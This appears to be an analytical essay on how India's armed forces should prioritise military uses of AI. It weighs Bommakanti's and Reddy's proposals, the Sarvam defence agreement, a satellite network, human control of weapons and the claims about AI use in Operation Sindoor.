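A separate October 2026 agreement between Sarvam and the Integrated Defence Staff runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). It covers research and training, among other areas, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026). Sarvam's Chanakya division, which the company keeps apart from its civilian business, will do the work. The IANS report, which draws on the company's announcement, gives no value for the agreement and does not mention the proposed centre.

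The government paid Sarvam to build civilian AI, and the armed forces then turned to the company for help, which is good evidence for Bommakanti's main argument. The example gives little support to his emphasis on factories, because Sarvam's strength is in software.

Sarvam's experience also supports Bommakanti's call for better data. Suri reports that the company had to train its models partly on synthetic data, which is text generated by other software, because there was too little good material from India. Much of the material that exists is scattered across government departments and private companies. Suri doubts that a single government platform will solve this and would prefer several data marketplaces. Those may work for language and commerce, but they won't offer recordings of Pakistani radar or Chinese submarines, so the armed forces have to collect, label and share that data themselves.

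It is unclear how much data the three services share. They share some in air defence. The government said in 2025 that the Army's Akashteer network, which tracks aircraft and helps assign weapons to them, connects to the Air Force's and the Navy's own systems. The Sarvam agreement, by contrast, gives the services access to the same models. IANS lists "data fusion" among the agreement's aims, but the Army and the Navy can use the same model without sharing their drone footage. Each service would then have to train the model on its own smaller collection, and the Navy's version might never learn to recognise a vehicle that the Army had filmed hundreds of times.

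## Which military uses should come first

In the 2020 paper, Bommakanti proposes a rule for choosing among India's military uses of AI but does not rank them. Bommakanti recommends that the government first decide which weapons systems deserve investment in AI and which missions suit it, then follow China in acquiring AI that adds to military effectiveness.

The rule is sensible but gives little help in choosing between projects, because every service can argue that its favourite makes it more effective. To choose between a drone that finds artillery and a program that predicts when truck engines will fail, a planner needs to know what each would cost, how soon it would work and how much harm its mistakes would do. Bommakanti doesn't compare uses in this way. His rule is at least a reason not to spread a small budget over every possible use.

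Bommakanti thought AI in China's air and missile defences might not threaten India much. He seems to have been more concerned about offensive systems: drones, long-range rockets, ballistic missiles and possibly unmanned submarines. An Indian planner could set priorities by asking what would counter each of these systems, but Bommakanti does not do this.

### Weapons, sensors and supply

In the 2021 article, Bommakanti divides military technology into support systems and weapons. Support is mostly logistics, meaning moving and supplying an army. He groups sensors with weapons, noting that some variants of a drone are used for surveillance and others for strikes. He considers support and weapons equally necessary for success, but spends nearly all of the article on weapons and sensors, where he sees some of the most promising AI.

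Bommakanti's main example of AI in logistics is DART (the Dynamic Analysis and Re-Planning Tool), which American planners used before the 1991 Gulf War. Moving an army's equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia involves thousands of linked decisions. A tank battalion needs a train to the port, a ship that can carry tanks, and fuel when it lands. One late ship can disrupt the plans for several other units. Software can rework the whole schedule quickly, and a human planner can then accept or change it.

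DART is a better model for India than Bommakanti's article suggests. He mentions it only briefly and does not draw this conclusion himself. DART had helped in a real operation 30 years before he wrote, and a scheduling mistake does much less harm than a mistaken decision to fire. India also has to supply large forces in the Himalayas, where snow closes roads and a missed delivery is hard to make up.

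Bommakanti's survey of Indian equipment instead covers unmanned systems, which show what the services had chosen to buy, whether or not they count as AI.

| Service | In use by 2021 | On order, planned or under consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Searcher and Heron drones for surveillance and finding targets; Daksh bomb-disposal robots | Four Herons on lease for the Chinese boundary; Rustom armed drones for artillery brigades; loitering missiles, which circle until they find a target |
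| Air Force | About five squadrons of Searcher II and Heron drones | Harpy and Harop weapons for destroying radars; Herons and Searchers with the same ability; 30 Predator B drones; the Heron TP, which can carry missiles |
| Navy | Searcher II and Heron drones for watching shipping and tracking Chinese submarines | Ten ship-based surveillance drones; armed drones |

The systems in use were overwhelmingly for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, while many of the planned ones were for strikes. Human operators remotely controlled all the drones in service, as well as the Daksh robots and DRDO's Muntra vehicle. Bommakanti finds the move towards armed drones unsurprising, since the United States, Israel, Russia and China had already made it. Their example explains why India wanted armed drones, but it doesn't show that they would help India more than better use of the surveillance drones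 it already had.

By contrast, R. Shashank Reddy of Carnegie India put logistics first in *How AI Can Help the Indian Armed Forces* (2018), calling it "arguably the lowest of the low-hanging fruits". Civilian companies had already built the technology, and several Indian firms knew it well. Cyber operations came second, because attacks arrive too fast for people to handle alone. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance came third, including both drones and software that searches their footage. Reddy's example was Project Maven, an American system that looked for threats in video from the war against the Islamic State. Reddy thought footage that would take a person days to review could take AI only a few hours.

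Reddy wanted uses that would be quick and uncontroversial, whereas Bommakanti wanted military effect. Reddy's test isn't enough by itself, because an easy use may make little difference in a war. But it deserved a lot of weight in India, where the services had little experience with machine learning. If a program misjudges the demand for tyres, a depot runs short and the Army learns something about the quality of its records, but a similar mistake by a targeting program may kill people.

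Even logistics poses difficulties, because stock records can reveal where units are and how much ammunition they have. Reddy accepted that private firms would need sensitive data to build these systems, and thought a legal "trust model" for sharing it might be harder to develop than the AI.

### The satellite network

Bommakanti's most detailed proposal for a particular military system is for a satellite network, which AI may draw on for data but which is not itself an AI system. In the 2023 report by Bommakanti and colleagues, he and Shimona Mohan argue that India's military satellites work too separately. They want a "space-ground integrated information network" that links satellites in several orbits to one another and to users on land, at sea and in the air.

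Without a relay, a satellite in low orbit that photographs a column of vehicles may have to wait until it passes over a ground station to send the picture down. In the proposed network, it could pass the picture to a higher satellite, which would send it on to a headquarters or an artillery unit. Bommakanti and Mohan expect the network to give commanders more complete information and better support for their decisions, and to get targets to weapons sooner. They also think it would help deter China from starting a war.

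Bommakanti and Mohan want satellites in several orbits because each orbit has a serious drawback. A geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, watches the same large part of the Earth continuously and can detect missile launches. But a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up and back, and there are so few of these satellites that losing one would be serious. They estimate that a Chinese anti-satellite missile would need about five hours to reach that height. The satellite would have time to move, but moving would burn fuel and shorten its life.

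Small satellites orbiting at 500 to 1,500 kilometres can relay a signal in about a hundredth of a second or less. They work with small terminals and are easier to replace, but their cameras and transmitters are weaker, so India would need many satellites.

A large number of satellites also gives hackers more ways in. Encryption would help, but it adds to the cost. Bommakanti and Mohan see a choice between sending data quickly at higher risk and paying for better protection. They think India may have to pay for that protection at least on the network that controls its nuclear weapons.

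They point to cyberattacks on Viasat and Starlink during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Viasat case only partly fits their argument that low orbits are more exposed, because the satellite was geostationary and the attackers got in through the ground network and disabled customers' modems. India would therefore have to protect the ground equipment whichever orbits it chose.

The proposal includes no cost estimate, and one of the two programmes it is modelled on, the American TSAT, is defunct, so it is hard to say whether India should build the network before cheaper projects. The argument for building it first is that many other uses depend on it. For example, software that combines sensor feeds is not much use if the feeds arrive an hour late.

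### Human control

Bommakanti comes closest to stating a view on human control when he discusses China. In the 2020 paper, he writes that China's challenge is to exploit automated warfare "without undermining human command". He suspects China may test weapons with less human involvement than the United States would accept, though he found no evidence that it wanted to remove people altogether.

He also describes two kinds of Chinese cruise missile then in development, a "fire and forget" type and one that a commander could redirect in flight or call off. Any country buying such missiles has to choose between the two, but Bommakanti does not say which India should prefer.

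In the two main texts, Bommakanti does not say which decisions Indian commanders must keep, whether a person must approve every strike, or who is responsible when a system makes a mistake. In 2021 he wrote that India's investment in strongly AI-driven autonomous systems had "hardly matched" that of the United States, Japan, Europe and China. In context, this reads more like a complaint about India's slow progress than approval of its caution.

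Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, the deputy chief of the Integrated Defence Staff, has since been more specific, in a February 2026 speech reproduced in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). He wanted the law to reserve some decisions for humans. He said the forces should treat AI-enabled systems as weapons rather than software and test them amid the dust, smoke and deception of a battlefield, and that commanders should know what data a system uses and how its makers trained it.

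Shinghal described a commander whose AI system recommended an immediate strike with high confidence. The commander paused and asked, "What does the machine not know?" A civilian evacuation had begun minutes earlier and was not yet in the data, so the system had mistaken civilians for enemy troops. Shinghal gave no place or date, so the story is best treated as an illustration.

It also shows that human control slows decisions. The main military argument for AI is speed, and the commander's pause used up some of the time the software had saved. Such a pause is acceptable when planning a convoy or studying yesterday's drone footage, but it may be impossible when a missile is seconds away, which is why Israel's Iron Dome can fire without human intervention. This is another reason to begin with logistics and analysis, where officers have time to check the AI's output.

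India's official position leaves room for autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI (2026), the peace research institute in Stockholm, India argued in 2025 that human judgement and oversight of such weapons are essential, at talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms. But India has not endorsed the declarations from the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. Lowy Institute's *India's military tech leap risks nuclear chasm* notes that a July 2022 government press release listed lethal autonomous weapons among the systems under development. India can call for oversight and still develop these weapons if "oversight" means that a person decides where and when a weapon may operate, without approving each shot, but that would be a much weaker safeguard than most people would expect.

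The October 2024 framework for evaluating trustworthy AI could help decide which military uses to invest in first. Manoj Joshi, an ORF fellow (not the Joshi who co-wrote the 2023 report), describes it in *AI in Modern Warfare* (2026) as risk-based, with specific measures for putting it into practice. Under such a framework, scheduling software could face fairly light tests, while a weapon that picks its own targets could face very demanding ones, so the safer uses would reach soldiers first.

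India has promoted the framework abroad. According to IANS, Kamaljeet Sehrawat, the MP who spoke for India at the United Nations that October, also said that India had co-sponsored the UN's first informal exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026. The best sign that the framework matters would be a system that the armed forces had rejected or delayed because of it, but neither Joshi nor IANS names one.

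### Operation Sindoor

The Army says it used AI heavily in the May 2025 fighting with Pakistan. Most of the details come from Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who then ran the Army's information systems and briefed reporters that October. In ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, Sahni says AI shortened the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, while keeping a "human in the loop". One tool collated electronic intelligence, and another, Trinetra, helped give commanders a common picture of the battlefield.

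Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) gives more of Sahni's account. Officers used AI to assess threats and review the previous three hours' events. They also produced heat maps at the joint control centre to help decide where to send resources. A weather app the Army developed with the India Meteorological Department gave forecasts for areas deep inside Pakistan. This is useful because wind can push a long-range shell well off course. Rediff says the forecasts covered 72 hours and ThePrint says 48.

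Sahni claims the system was 94 percent accurate in predicting where a gun or missile unit would be. It combined 26 years of data on Pakistani military movements with live feeds. In the Tribune's headline, *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*, the figure describes hitting targets, but in the article itself and in ThePrint it describes locating them.

Even as a figure for locating targets, 94 percent means little unless we know how the Army calculated it. It could mean that 94 of every 100 places the system picked held a gun, that the system found 94 of every 100 guns, or that it labelled 94 of every 100 map squares correctly. The last would be much less impressive, because if only 5 squares in 100 hold a gun, a program that calls every square empty is right 95 percent of the time. The news reports do not say which measure Sahni meant or who checked the figure.

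An outside account, Peri's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025), puts more weight on networks. It credits linked air defences with stopping waves of Pakistani drones, including more than 600 at once, and notes that upgraded old guns worked well against small drones. Peri's top priorities are networking, merging sensor data and persistent ISR, and he does not mention AI. AI may still have helped, since it could be part of the software that merges the data. But Peri's account supports Bommakanti and Mohan's emphasis on connecting sensors and weapons.

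Tarapore (2026), in *Tactical Successes and Strategic Challenges in Indian Defense Policy*, judges that India largely prevailed tactically but lost some aircraft on the first night. Press reports suggest that Indian intelligence had underestimated the range of Pakistan's air-to-air missiles, and that Pakistan's fighters had good data links to its sensors. Long-term data on Pakistan's gun positions would not have corrected the mistake about missile range. Tarapore also warns that the outcome should not reassure India about China, whose forces have better versions of the equipment and a more elaborate network.

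The one claimed success against China comes from Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana, who heads the Strategic Forces Command. Joshi reports that Rana told a February 2026 summit that the Army had used predictive AI tools against Chinese forces who tried to overwhelm Indian positions in the Yangtse sector of the boundary in December 2022. Observers had previously assumed that the United States warned India. Both here and in Sahni's account, officers mainly credit AI with finding and predicting things, which favours ISR as an early priority.

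### The Army's plan for 2027

The Army's plan is much less selective. It aims to integrate AI fully into its operations by 2027, according to The Tribune's *India AI Summit gives a glimpse of artificial intelligence systems in use*. The intended uses include command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber warfare, training, drones and defences against them, logistics, and predicting when equipment will need repair. Bommakanti's rule would require the Army to say which of these uses matter most, but it hasn't done so in the published list.

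The ten systems that the Army showed at the February 2026 summit were more modest, and none was a weapon. They included a program that marks exams, a device that detects drowsy drivers, a vehicle tracker, and software that predicts landslides and avalanches. The Army had chosen them partly for their civilian uses, so they are not a fair sample of its work, but they suggest that support tools were among the first to become usable.

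*Army Central Command Chief on Tech-Driven Warfare* (2026), an IANS report from July, describes work with Microsoft and Gati Shakti Vishwavidyalaya, a transport university, to bring more AI into military logistics. More than eight years earlier, Reddy had called logistics the easiest place to start.

Joshi argues for a narrower approach than the Army's. He thinks India can't realistically compete with China in every area of AI, and notes that China had hundreds of thousands of GPUs, many times India's total. He wants the forces to concentrate on "asymmetric" capabilities, which are usually relatively cheap but expensive for a stronger opponent to counter. Like Bommakanti's rule, his advice doesn't specify which capabilities qualify.

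One candidate is the drone swarm that the Army acquired in February 2023, which Joshi describes but does not rank. The drones can reportedly strike at least 50 kilometres into enemy territory and home in on moving armoured columns. They would be a cheap way to threaten expensive tanks, but India most needs to settle how much a human must decide with weapons like these.
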